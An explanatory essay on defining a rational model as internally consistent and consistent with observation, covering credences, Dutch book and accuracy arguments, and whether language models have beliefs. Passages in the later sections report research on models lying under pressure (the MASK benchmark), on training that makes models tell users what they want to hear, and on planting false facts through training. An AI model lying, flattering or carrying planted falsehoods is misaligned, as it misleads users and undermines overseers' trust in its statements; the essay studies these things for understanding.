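# Defining a rational model as one that is internally consistent and consistent with observation

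## The two requirements and the terms they use

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs, decisions and the reasoning behind them. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly applied it to humans, but it also makes sense for anything that learns about its surroundings and forms expectations from what it has learned, including a computer program. Under one definition that covers all these cases, a model of the world is rational if and only if it is internally consistent and consistent with observation. The first requirement is that the model's beliefs do not contradict one another, and the second is that they fit the available observations.

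This two-part definition is a working one and belongs to no particular author. Most of the difficulties are in its details. One question is how strict the ban on contradiction is, and whether it covers beliefs that fall short of certainty. Another is what counts as agreeing with an observation, since a forecast of "probably rain" is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The definition also uses "if and only if", which makes each requirement necessary and the two together sufficient. A single rational model that violated either requirement would therefore refute it, and so would a single irrational model that met both. The requirements may even conflict, since evidence sometimes supports beliefs that cannot all be true.

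### World models

A world model is what a system has learned about the state and behavior of its environment, which it uses to make predictions. AI researchers use the term in several ways. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines one as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory begins *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) by complaining that researchers haven't agreed on what the term means. The team proposes a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, within the limits of finite computing power.

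The same team distinguishes two goals researchers have for such a model. Some want understanding, meaning a compact internal state that represents the objects, relations and causes behind the data. Others want prediction, and judge the model by how well it simulates what happens next. A system can meet one goal without the other. For example, a video generator may produce lifelike futures but fail to represent the hidden causes that someone controlling a robot would need to know.

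Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a more exact account, and theirs is about what goes on inside a network. Their idea is that a network contains a world model when its internal state mirrors the structure of whatever produced its data. Call the world W. Some process of observation, α, turns the state of the world into data, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal activations. Now take a simplified picture of the world, M, in the way that a floor plan is a simplified picture of a living room. There are two routes to M. One runs directly from the world, through a function φ that does the simplifying. The other runs through the data and the network, and ends with a function g that reads M off the activations. The network contains the world model M if both routes arrive at the same place:

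φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

The equality only needs to be approximate, since real networks rarely satisfy it exactly. But φ and g must both be simple functions. Otherwise, g could perform the whole computation by itself, and every network would qualify.

One of their examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here W is the reviewers and their moods, the data is the text, M is the sentiment, φ is a human reader labelling the review, and g reads only that neuron. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, so the neuron influenced the output as well as correlating with the input.

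Li and colleagues say explicitly that their account concerns internals, not accuracy. A lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but they think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Their account is not enough for a definition of rationality, though. It requires M to be an image of W, so anything that counts as a model already matches reality to some degree. A system whose internal state bore no simple relation to anything real would have no world model under this account, so nobody could criticise it for having an irrational one. The two-part definition needs a broader sense of "model" that includes bad models. It also needs claims that could be true or false, which a sentiment neuron doesn't obviously supply.

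### Beliefs, credences and evidence

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it. Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. Whether a language model has such attitudes is a separate, disputed question.

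Belief in this sense has no degrees. One believes a claim, disbelieves it, or withholds judgment. But people are surer of some beliefs than of others, and philosophers use credences to describe the difference. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson (2020) writes that she believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but that her credence is about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Philosophers disagree about whether belief is just high credence, credence is a belief about probabilities, or neither reduces to the other.

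The two-part definition doesn't require settling that dispute, but it must treat belief and credence separately, because contradiction takes a different form in each. A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has not flatly asserted either, so the test for logical consistency doesn't apply, but the credences are incoherent because they should add up to 1.

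Evidence is the information a believer has that bears on whether a claim is true. Information the believer lacks doesn't count. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) illustrates this with two cases. In the first, someone orders a gin and tonic, and the barman serves a glass of petrol that looks and smells exactly like one. In the second, the petrol looks and smells like petrol and the glass is in a mechanic's garage, but the drinker still believes it is gin and tonic. Both drinkers are wrong, but only the second is irrational, because only the second had evidence that pointed to petrol. So rationality is not the same as getting the facts right, and a model that has learned from misleading data may be rational but mistaken.

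Epistemic rationality concerns what one believes, and practical rationality concerns what one does. The two-part definition covers only epistemic rationality. In *Rationality*, Sosis and Bishop (2013), who prefer the term "theoretical" to "epistemic", contrast reasoning that leads to the belief that Socrates is a man with reasoning that leads to buying a video game for $49. Two people with the same credence in rain can sensibly make different decisions about taking an umbrella, since one of them may not mind getting wet.

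### A weather model and two ways to spoil it

Suppose that a model learns to forecast rain from 100 days of records. For each day an observer noted whether the barometer fell in the morning and whether rain followed. The barometer fell on 40 days, and rain came on 30 of them. It did not fall on the other 60, and rain came on 6 of those. A model that copies these frequencies has a credence of 0.75 in rain given a fall (30 out of 40) and 0.10 in rain given no fall (6 out of 60). Its credence in rain overall is 0.36, and the figures hang together:

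0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36

A model that simply copies the frequencies from 100 days is good enough as a baseline, though one might doubt that a model should do this. The table compares this model with two faulty ones.

| Credence in | Model that matches the record | Inconsistent model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fall in the barometer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| rain, given a fall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
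| rain, given no fall | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| rain together with a fall | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| rain overall | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The inconsistent model has a credence of 0.36 in rain and 0.40 in rain with a falling barometer. This is wrong whatever the weather, because every day with rain and a falling barometer is a day with rain. People make the same mistake. Sosis and Bishop describe the best-known demonstration, in which subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of political protest. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller.

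This model's three forecasts of rain all match the record, so if only those are scored, the model fails internal consistency but not consistency with observation. However, rain and a fall came together on 30 days in 100, so an observer who also counted those days would see that 0.40 is too high. The frequencies in a single complete record always obey the axioms of probability, so credences that match all of them are automatically coherent. Internal consistency therefore adds a separate requirement only where the record has gaps or nobody has checked the credences against it.

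The swapped model has the opposite fault. Its credences obey the axioms, since 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.49, which is its overall credence in rain. (If that credence had stayed at 0.36, the model would have been incoherent too.) But in this model a falling barometer is a sign of dry weather, while in the record rain followed a fall three times out of four. This error can be found only by comparing the model with the 100 days of observations.

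Philosophers discuss more extreme versions of the swapped model. Sosis and Bishop mention a person who assigns a high probability to being Napoleon and adjusts every other credence to fit. They also take a more ordinary case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Mary expects to see a box of Cheerios when she looks in the closet. She believes she is looking there now, and she sees no Cheerios. To be consistent, she must give something up, but consistency doesn't determine what. Normally she should give up her expectation about the cereal rather than her belief about what she sees. Sosis and Bishop conclude that rationality involves giving experience at least some initial weight, which coherence alone does not ensure. In the two-part definition, that weight has to come from the requirement of consistency with observation.

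### Structural and substantive rationality

The two requirements resemble a distinction philosophers draw between structural and substantive rationality. Attitudes are structurally rational when they fit together, and substantively rational when they respond correctly to reasons, which for beliefs are mainly evidence. Fogal and Worsnip argue that these are two different kinds of rationality, using the example of two brothers. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but after several failed attempts he also believes that he can't fly. Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly too. Tim is less rational than Tom in that he has two beliefs that go against his evidence rather than one, but more rational in that his beliefs are consistent. Some philosophers reject the division. John Broome has argued that rationality consists only of coherence,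 while others hold that it consists only of responding to reasons.

The brothers also show how this pair of terms differs from the two-part definition. On Fogal and Worsnip's view, each brother gets two verdicts, neither of which cancels the other, whereas the two-part definition gives each brother one verdict, and both fail. The philosophers' terms also cover intentions as well as beliefs. Someone who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, knows that this requires keeping a tally, and doesn't intend to keep one is structurally irrational, even if nothing is wrong with her beliefs.

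A more important difference is that responding to evidence is more than agreeing with it. If someone picked the weather model's credences at random and happened to get 0.75 and 0.10, those credences would fit the 100 days as well as any, even though the record had no influence on them. A defender of the substantive standard can object to this, but it is much less clear that the two-part definition gives grounds for objecting.

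"Fitting together" can also mean more than the absence of contradiction. In *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, Fogal adds a sister, Tam, who believes that Superman can fly, that he loves pasta, and that she doesn't care about him. Her beliefs meet the weaker standard of internal consistency because they don't conflict, but they don't support one another either, and Fogal denies that such a set is fully coherent.

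### Coherence and correspondence in psychology

The other older pair comes from Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who wanted to make sense of a split in research on human judgment. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes his 1996 statements. Researchers who use a coherence criterion ask whether a judgment is internally consistent, "irrespective of whether the judgment is empirically accurate", while those who use a correspondence criterion ask whether it is accurate, however the person arrived at it. Hammond thought the choice of criterion largely determined the result. People often look incompetent by coherence criteria, but well adapted to their surroundings by correspondence criteria.

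Hammond treats coherence and correspondence as two ways of assessing the same subject, and a researcher can use either without the other. The two-part definition requires a model to meet both of its requirements. Correspondence also compares a judgment with the fact it is about, while fit with observation compares it with the record. Suppose the barometer falls on day 101, the model that matches the record has a credence of 0.75 in rain, and the day stays dry. The forecast did rather badly by the correspondence criterion, even though it fitted everything anyone had observed at the time.

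In *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction*, Polonioli (2015) describes how later authors changed the meanings of Hammond's terms. They used "coherence" to mean agreement with some formal model of good reasoning, and broadened "correspondence" to include speed, low effort and even evolutionary fitness. Polonioli proposes replacing both terms with "rule-based" and "goal-based" rationality. That may well suit psychologists who study decisions alongside judgments. Hammond's original meanings are more useful for a definition that is only about belief, because a quick, easy way of forecasting the weather can serve its user very well without being any more accurate.

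## Whether a learned model has beliefs that can be judged

Josh Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, used the example of a book to explain to MIT Technology Review why language models contradict themselves. Page 5 of the book contains the claim that pizza is the best food, and page 17 the claim that pasta is. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes his reply to anyone who wonders what the book really thinks: "It's a book!" The two claims contradict each other, but it would be odd to call the book irrational, because a book has no beliefs that could be inconsistent.

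Anthropic's experiments on its language model, Claude, found that it uses one mechanism to identify bananas as yellow and another to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true, with nothing connecting the two. When the model contradicts itself, the answers may therefore come from different parts of the network. The news site The Decoder suggests that expecting humanlike coherence from such a system could be a category error. The finding doesn't establish this, because two unconnected mechanisms can still agree, and people might also use different mechanisms to name a color and to check a sentence about it.

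The example exposes a gap in the two-part definition, which doesn't exclude everything that can't be rational. The book in the example fails the definition, as it should, but a good tide table passes because it contains no contradictions and agrees with the observed tides. Calling a tide table rational is absurd, so the definition has to apply only to things that have beliefs, and it is not obvious that a language model has any.

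### Which language models ought to be coherent

Something is arational if standards of rationality don't apply to it, and irrational if they apply and it falls short. A toaster is arational, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether standards of rationality apply to a language model depends on how developers trained it.

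They first set aside a "deflationary" sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. A chess program that wins its games is rational in this sense, whatever goes on inside it. In the "representational" sense, "rational" applies to internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and to behavior that arises from them in the right way. The two-part definition is about beliefs, so it needs the representational sense.

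Something can carry information without having beliefs. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues claim that even a genuine representation of the world need not be a belief, because falsehood makes a belief defective but doesn't make every representation defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but it isn't a mistake to imagine being one.

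A model that has only gone through pre-training has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its internal states function correctly if they help with that prediction. The model may well have built a world model for this purpose, but a false and simpler world model would not be a defect if it predicted the text better. So truth is not the standard for these states, and on this argument none of them is a belief. Consistency isn't a standard for them either. The world people learn from contains no contradictions, but the model's text is full of them, and a model that learns the text well should reproduce them.

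Fine-tuning can change this. After pre-training, developers usually train a model further, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the answers they prefer. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire truth as a further aim and can become beliefs. Consistency then becomes a standard too, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera, or training text selected for being true, could have the same effect. Text that merely happens to be true would not, because whether a state is a belief depends on what it is for.

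This relies heavily on the raters, who can only reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues admit. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say the same kind of training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is a different aim from truth. They also object to inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. This doesn't quite refute Hofweber and colleagues, who allow that a pre-trained model may represent the world correctly and deny only that doing so is its job. But if selection for reproduction could produce states whose job is to be true, it is hard to see why selection for predicting text could not.

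Even a model fine-tuned for truthfulness was first trained on contradictory text, so if it contradicts itself, the cause may be a failure to be consistent or accurate learning of its text. Hofweber and colleagues say that tests on existing models can't easily separate the two. They recommend pre-training a model from scratch on text with a known amount of inconsistency, which would help to explain a contradiction. The explanation matters less for the two-part definition, because inconsistent beliefs fail the first requirement wherever they came from.

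### Reading credences off a model's answers

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but credences apply to whole propositions. Hofweber and colleagues link the two through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The basic idea is to put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and see how much probability it gives to "yes". That number alone is too low. Some of the probability goes to other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all assenting replies and call the total as(p). Some goes to replies that avoid the question, so they also add up the dissenting replies, ds(p), and ignore everything else:

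cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether it will rain tomorrow. It gives a probability of 0.45 to assenting replies, 0.15 to dissenting ones, and 0.40 to remarks about being an AI that can't see the weather. Its credence in rain is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. When asked whether it will not rain, the model gives 0.20 to assent and 0.30 to dissent, so its credence in no rain is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this. They treat consistency between the answers about a claim and its negation as a requirement of rationality rather than part of the definition of credence, so that tests of the probability axioms can find violations.

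The formula gives a number for every language model, including pre-trained models, which by the paper's own argument generally have no beliefs. Having such a number therefore isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs. The formula also fails for a model that lies, because it captures only the belief that the model's answers express.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying by comparing what a model says about the same proposition with and without pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false about it. The researchers also ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. On their definition, a model has a belief only if its neutral answers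 are consistent, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. Another language model interprets the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. Among ten well-known models from early 2025 or before, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the method still matters because anyone who took every statement at face value would mistake lies for inconsistent beliefs. But Ren and colleagues classify a model as having "no belief" when its neutral answers conflict, so their test can never find inconsistent beliefs, at least about a single proposition. A person who keeps changing her answer about the poverty rate might have no view on it or two conflicting ones, and MASK doesn't distinguish these cases.

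### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the model, where researchers can inspect everything, for a representation of truth, which is something that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. The usual tool is a probe, a separate model that estimates whether the language model treats a sentence as true, using only the language model's internal activations.

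"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets four standards, each a matter of degree, for the representations a probe finds: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The probe's readings should be accurate on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. They should also come close to obeying logic or the probability axioms, cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. The same representation, decoded in the same way, should work across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

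Earlier work shows that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones. Burns and colleagues had relied mainly on coherence, and their method was also fragile, because properties other than truth are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "most Westerners believe this".

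Unlike tracks in the snow, a belief is used by the system that contains it. Researchers can test for use by altering a representation and checking whether the output changes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, features (patterns of internal activity with a recognizable meaning) marked 1945 as the correct answer. Suppressing these features on 1945 and injecting them into a wrong answer changed the model's choice. The model therefore uses the marker, but a marker that worked only for multiple-choice questions would fall short on uniformity.

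The accuracy standard is stricter than either part of the two-part definition. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which would allow for a model that someone had trained on falsehoods. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain a model's success. That is a sensible standard for finding beliefs, but a definition of rationality needs the more lenient one. Otherwise, a drinker who believes he has been served gin when the barman has given him petrol would count as irrational.

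### Whether the definition is circular

Coherence and accuracy seem to be conditions for having beliefs at all, and very similar conditions are supposed to make beliefs rational. If only a coherent and accurate system can have beliefs, it is unclear how any believer could fail the two-part definition. This problem is older than language models. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that making sense of a person's beliefs requires assuming that most of them are true and that they largely cohere. David Lewis held a similar view, but thought that interpreters should also attribute to people the errors that the interpreters would have made with the same evidence and training.

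A model needs some coherence and accuracy to have beliefs at all, and more to be rational. Similarly, someone has to make mostly legal moves to be playing chess, but can still play badly. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, only coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. An interpreter of an unknown language likewise starts by assuming that the speaker is right about easy matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, without assuming that the speaker is right about monetary policy. The weather model that is more confident of both rain and a falling barometer than of rain alone is incoherent, but it also has several sensible credences, so it meets the minimum for having beliefs.

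This reply seems right, but it leaves some cases unclear. A model that constantly contradicts itself might be a very irrational believer or no believer at all, and we may not be able to tell which from its answers. Researchers who picked a probe because its readings were coherent also can't cite those readings as evidence that the model is coherent, because that would be circular. The Minimal Assent Connection is safer here because it doesn't force the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1.

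### Beliefs inferred from behavior

Another approach is to work backwards from what a system does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this recovers a world model from any sufficiently capable agent. By a world model they mean estimates of transition probabilities, that is, of how likely an action in one state is to lead to another. Their agent pursues goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

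√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can manage 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 if it can manage 201. The proof uses either-or goals. The option the agent pursues is evidence of which was more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent but not that it is rational, so they don't presuppose the coherence that a test of rationality would look for. They do assume a finite, fully observed environment whose probabilities never change. They also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveal nothing useful about these probabilities. The theorem shows that the agent's way of choosing contains the information, but not that any of the agent's states aims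 at truth. A dictionary also contains information, so someone who denies that dictionaries have beliefs can accept the theorem without concluding that the agent has beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) try something similar with language models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments in which either of two conditions might have produced the higher average. For each case they collected 16 outputs, some of which were probabilities or ratings and others decisions, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

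If a model has a belief about the case, a single number z between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 outputs. Smolin and Wilder required the probability of each yes-or-no decision to move in one direction as z increases, because without a restriction of this kind a single number could encode any behavior. They then inferred z from some outputs and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Some of these models gave answers that looked incompatible, such as giving an event a 60% probability but refusing a bet on it at 2:1. Smolin and Wilder think such a model can sometimes have a single underlying belief but a faulty way of converting it into numbers and decisions.

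This is good evidence that the strongest models have something that works like a credence, but much weaker evidence that they are rational. All 16 outputs concern the same unknown, so a model could do perfectly and still give a conjunction more credence than one of its parts. A model can also be predictable without being right. The swapped weather model, which predicts rain when the barometer doesn't fall, is as predictable as the model that matches the record.

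Smolin and Wilder also ask whose beliefs these are. They might belong to the base model (here, the trained network apart from any conversation), to an instance of it in one conversation, or to a persona it adopts. The answer affects what counts as inconsistency, because two personas that disagree are no more irrational than two people who disagree. To investigate, they let a model reason about a case, branched it into separate continuations, and compared the beliefs they elicited from each. The beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it is sometimes useful to attribute them to an instance rather than to the base model. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled the question. Batson has said that a person may be talking to Claude and then find they are talking to something else. If beliefs belong to personas, the earlier and later answers would then come from different believers,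 and a contradiction between them would not make either believer irrational.

### Correct answers and wrong decisions

A model's answer to a factual question may not match its decisions that depend on the fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and compared them with models trained on true statements in the same positions. Their direct test checked whether the true or the false capital was more likely to end a sentence about the country. The other test was a game with eight cards, each naming a city. The model couldn't see the cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best matched its answers, so the choice of card could change only if the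 answers did.

After the false training, the models favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but their answers led to its card in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. The clearest example is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which favored Berlin as the capital of France in 99.6% of direct tests but still reached the card for Paris in 96.1% of games. It had probably learned the training sentences without much change to whatever it uses to answer other questions about France.

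The opposite mismatch also occurred. After 500 false statements per fact, the two smallest models each still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so by the direct test they had kept those facts. Yet 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's card changed from the true capital to the false one came from these cases, as did 12 of 18 for the next smallest. The comparable figures for pairs of truthfully trained models were about 3 and 1.5. The direct test did not detect the change because it records only which capital scores higher. In the smallest model, the true capital's lead in these cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token.

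All eight models are small by current standards, and the smallest found the right card in only 56.5% of games even after truthful training. Smolin and Wilder didn't plant any falsehoods, but their results suggest that stronger models act more consistently on a single belief. For models like Tian and Rizoiu's, though, a correct answer to a factual question is weak evidence of a true belief, if a belief has to guide what the model does in other tasks. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the truth after planting a falsehood, the models recovered the correct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

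## What internal consistency requires

Beliefs can conflict in more or less obvious ways, so the requirement of internal consistency comes in several strengths. The weakest version only forbids believing both a claim and its negation. The strongest covers every credence a model has, and no person or computer could fully meet it.

### From contradictory pairs to coherent credences

A model contradicts itself if it believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it won't. Contradictory pairs like this are easy to look for, but three or more beliefs can also be inconsistent together even if every pair of them is consistent. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao et al., 2025) gives an example with three points on a line. A model claims that A is to the left of B, that B is to the left of C, and that C is between A and B. Any two of these claims could be true together,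 but not all three.

The two-part definition requires that it be logically possible for all of a model's beliefs to be true together. Some philosophers doubt that this requirement is always reasonable because of the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

Closure under deduction means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. A model that places A to the left of B and B to the left of C, but contains no belief about the order of A and C, is consistent without being closed. If a model's beliefs were closed, banning contradictory pairs would be enough to ensure consistency, because beliefs that can't all be true entail some claim and its negation, and a closed set would contain both. But closure is too demanding, because every belief has endlessly many consequences. For example, "it will rain" entails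 "it will rain or pizza is the best food." Gilbert Harman objected that such consequences would only clutter the mind. The two-part definition doesn't require closure, because failing to draw a conclusion isn't a contradiction.

Coherence is the corresponding requirement for credences. For a finite set of claims, there are three axioms of probability:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every claim A.
- P(T) = 1 for every claim T that logic guarantees to be true.
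- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B can't both be true.

Most tests of coherence use consequences of these axioms. "Rain or no rain" is guaranteed to be true and its two parts exclude each other, so P(rain) + P(no rain) = 1. Another consequence is that if A entails B, then P(A) is at most P(B). When A entails B, there are two ways for B to be true, with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

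This is the rule that most people break in the Linda example.

The axioms also restore a limited form of closure. A coherent model that assigns credence 1 to some claims must assign credence 1 to everything they entail. For credences below 1, the philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the doubt about an entailed conclusion (1 minus its credence) is never more than the sum of the doubts about the premises. With ten premises at 0.95 each, a coherent model could therefore assign the conclusion a credence as low as 0.50, but no lower.

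### The Dutch book argument

Suppose that a weather model has a credence of 0.36 in rain tomorrow and 0.74 in no rain. These add up to 1.10, so they are incoherent. The oldest argument that this is a fault involves a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It has four premises:

1. Someone with a credence of c in a claim should regard c dollars as a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true.
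2. If two bets are each fair, buying both is fair.
3. If credences violate the axioms, then some set of bets at the corresponding prices is certain to lose money.
4. Credences are defective if they make a certain loss look fair.

The argument is that incoherent credences are defective because they can lead a model to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. In the example, the model should be willing to pay $0.36 for a bet on rain and $0.74 for a bet on no rain. The two bets cost $1.10 and exactly one of them pays a dollar, so the model loses $0.10 whether it rains or not. If the credences had added up to 0.90 instead, a bookmaker could have bought the bets from the model and made the same profit.

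Bruno de Finetti proved the mathematical part of the Dutch book argument in 1937. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that the theorem works in both directions, so a set of credences is open to a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. Both directions are necessary because there would be no reason to prefer coherent credences if they could also lead to certain losses.

One might object that the model can refuse to bet, or can buy the first bet, notice that the second would guarantee a loss, and turn it down. And if its credences are faulty only because it might lose money, the fault seems practical rather than epistemic.

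The usual reply is that the bets are only an illustration. Together they guarantee a dollar, so a model that values them at $1.10 is valuing the same thing in two incompatible ways, even if nobody ever offers it a bet. This answers the complaint about money, but it relies heavily on the premise that two bets that are fair separately are also fair together. Someone who doubts that the probabilities of exclusive claims should add up has much the same reason to doubt that the prices of bets on them should. The Dutch book argument is therefore more useful for showing people who already accept this premise what follows from it than for persuading people who don't.

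### The accuracy argument

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James Joyce tried to defend coherence without mentioning money. He assumed that credences should be accurate, meaning close to 1 for true claims and close to 0 for false ones, and that there is a reasonable way to measure how far they are from this. He also assumed that credences are defective if other credences are more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. The mathematical premise is that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts, while coherent credences never do. It follows that incoherent credences are defective.

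A common measure is the total squared error, where lower is better. If it rains, the model with credences of 0.36 and 0.74 scores (1 − 0.36)² + (0 − 0.74)² = 0.9572. The table compares this model with two coherent alternatives.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 and 0.74 | 0.9572 | 0.1972 |
| 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.9522 | 0.1922 |
| 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.8192 | 0.2592 |

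The pair 0.31 and 0.69 does better in both cases. Subtracting half of the 0.10 excess from each credence gives this pair, which is the closest coherent one. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, explains why this always works. Each way the world could be corresponds to a point, such as (1, 0) for rain, and the coherent credences are all the weighted averages of these points. The coherent point nearest to an incoherent one is closer to every possible world, and its squared error is lower by at least the squared distance between the two. Here the squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is exactly the improvement in the table.

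One objection is that the result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we add up the errors without squaring them, the incoherent pair scores 1.38 in the rain and 0.62 when it is dry. The coherent pair 0.31 and 0.69 gets the same scores, and no coherent pair beats them in both cases. Defenders of the argument respond that plain error is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect a lower plain error from reporting 1 than from reporting 0.7. Squared error doesn't have this problem, and neither does any other "strictly proper" measure. By definition, every coherent believer expects her own credences to score best on such a measure. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the argument works for every continuous measure of this kind. This is a good reply, but a strictly proper measure already favors coherent credences, so a skeptic might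 ask why we should use one.

The 100 days of records support credences of 0.36 in rain and 0.64 in dry weather, the pair in the last row of the table. Over those days, this pair has an average error of 0.4608, compared with 0.4658 for 0.31 and 0.69 and 0.4708 for the incoherent pair, 0.36 and 0.74. But on dry days it has a larger error than the incoherent pair. Changing to 0.31 and 0.69 is guaranteed to reduce the incoherent pair's error whether or not it rains, but it moves the credence in rain away from the 0.36 that the records support. The accuracy argument therefore gives the model a reason not to keep the incoherent pair, but it doesn't determine which coherent credences the model should adopt.

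### Why no finite system meets the ideal

The axioms require certainty about every logical truth, however complicated, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If mathematics counts as part of logic here, a mathematician with a credence of 0.8 in a conjecture is incoherent, because the axioms require a credence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Yet 0.8 may be very sensible until someone finds a proof.

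Even checking a large set of beliefs for contradictions can take too long. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks beliefs with a truth table, spending only as long on each line as light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, it could check a set of about 138 logically independent beliefs, and each additional belief would double the time. Some methods are faster than truth tables, but no known method is fast in every case. Checking consistency is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Dragonevskiy notes that checking coherence is also NP-complete.

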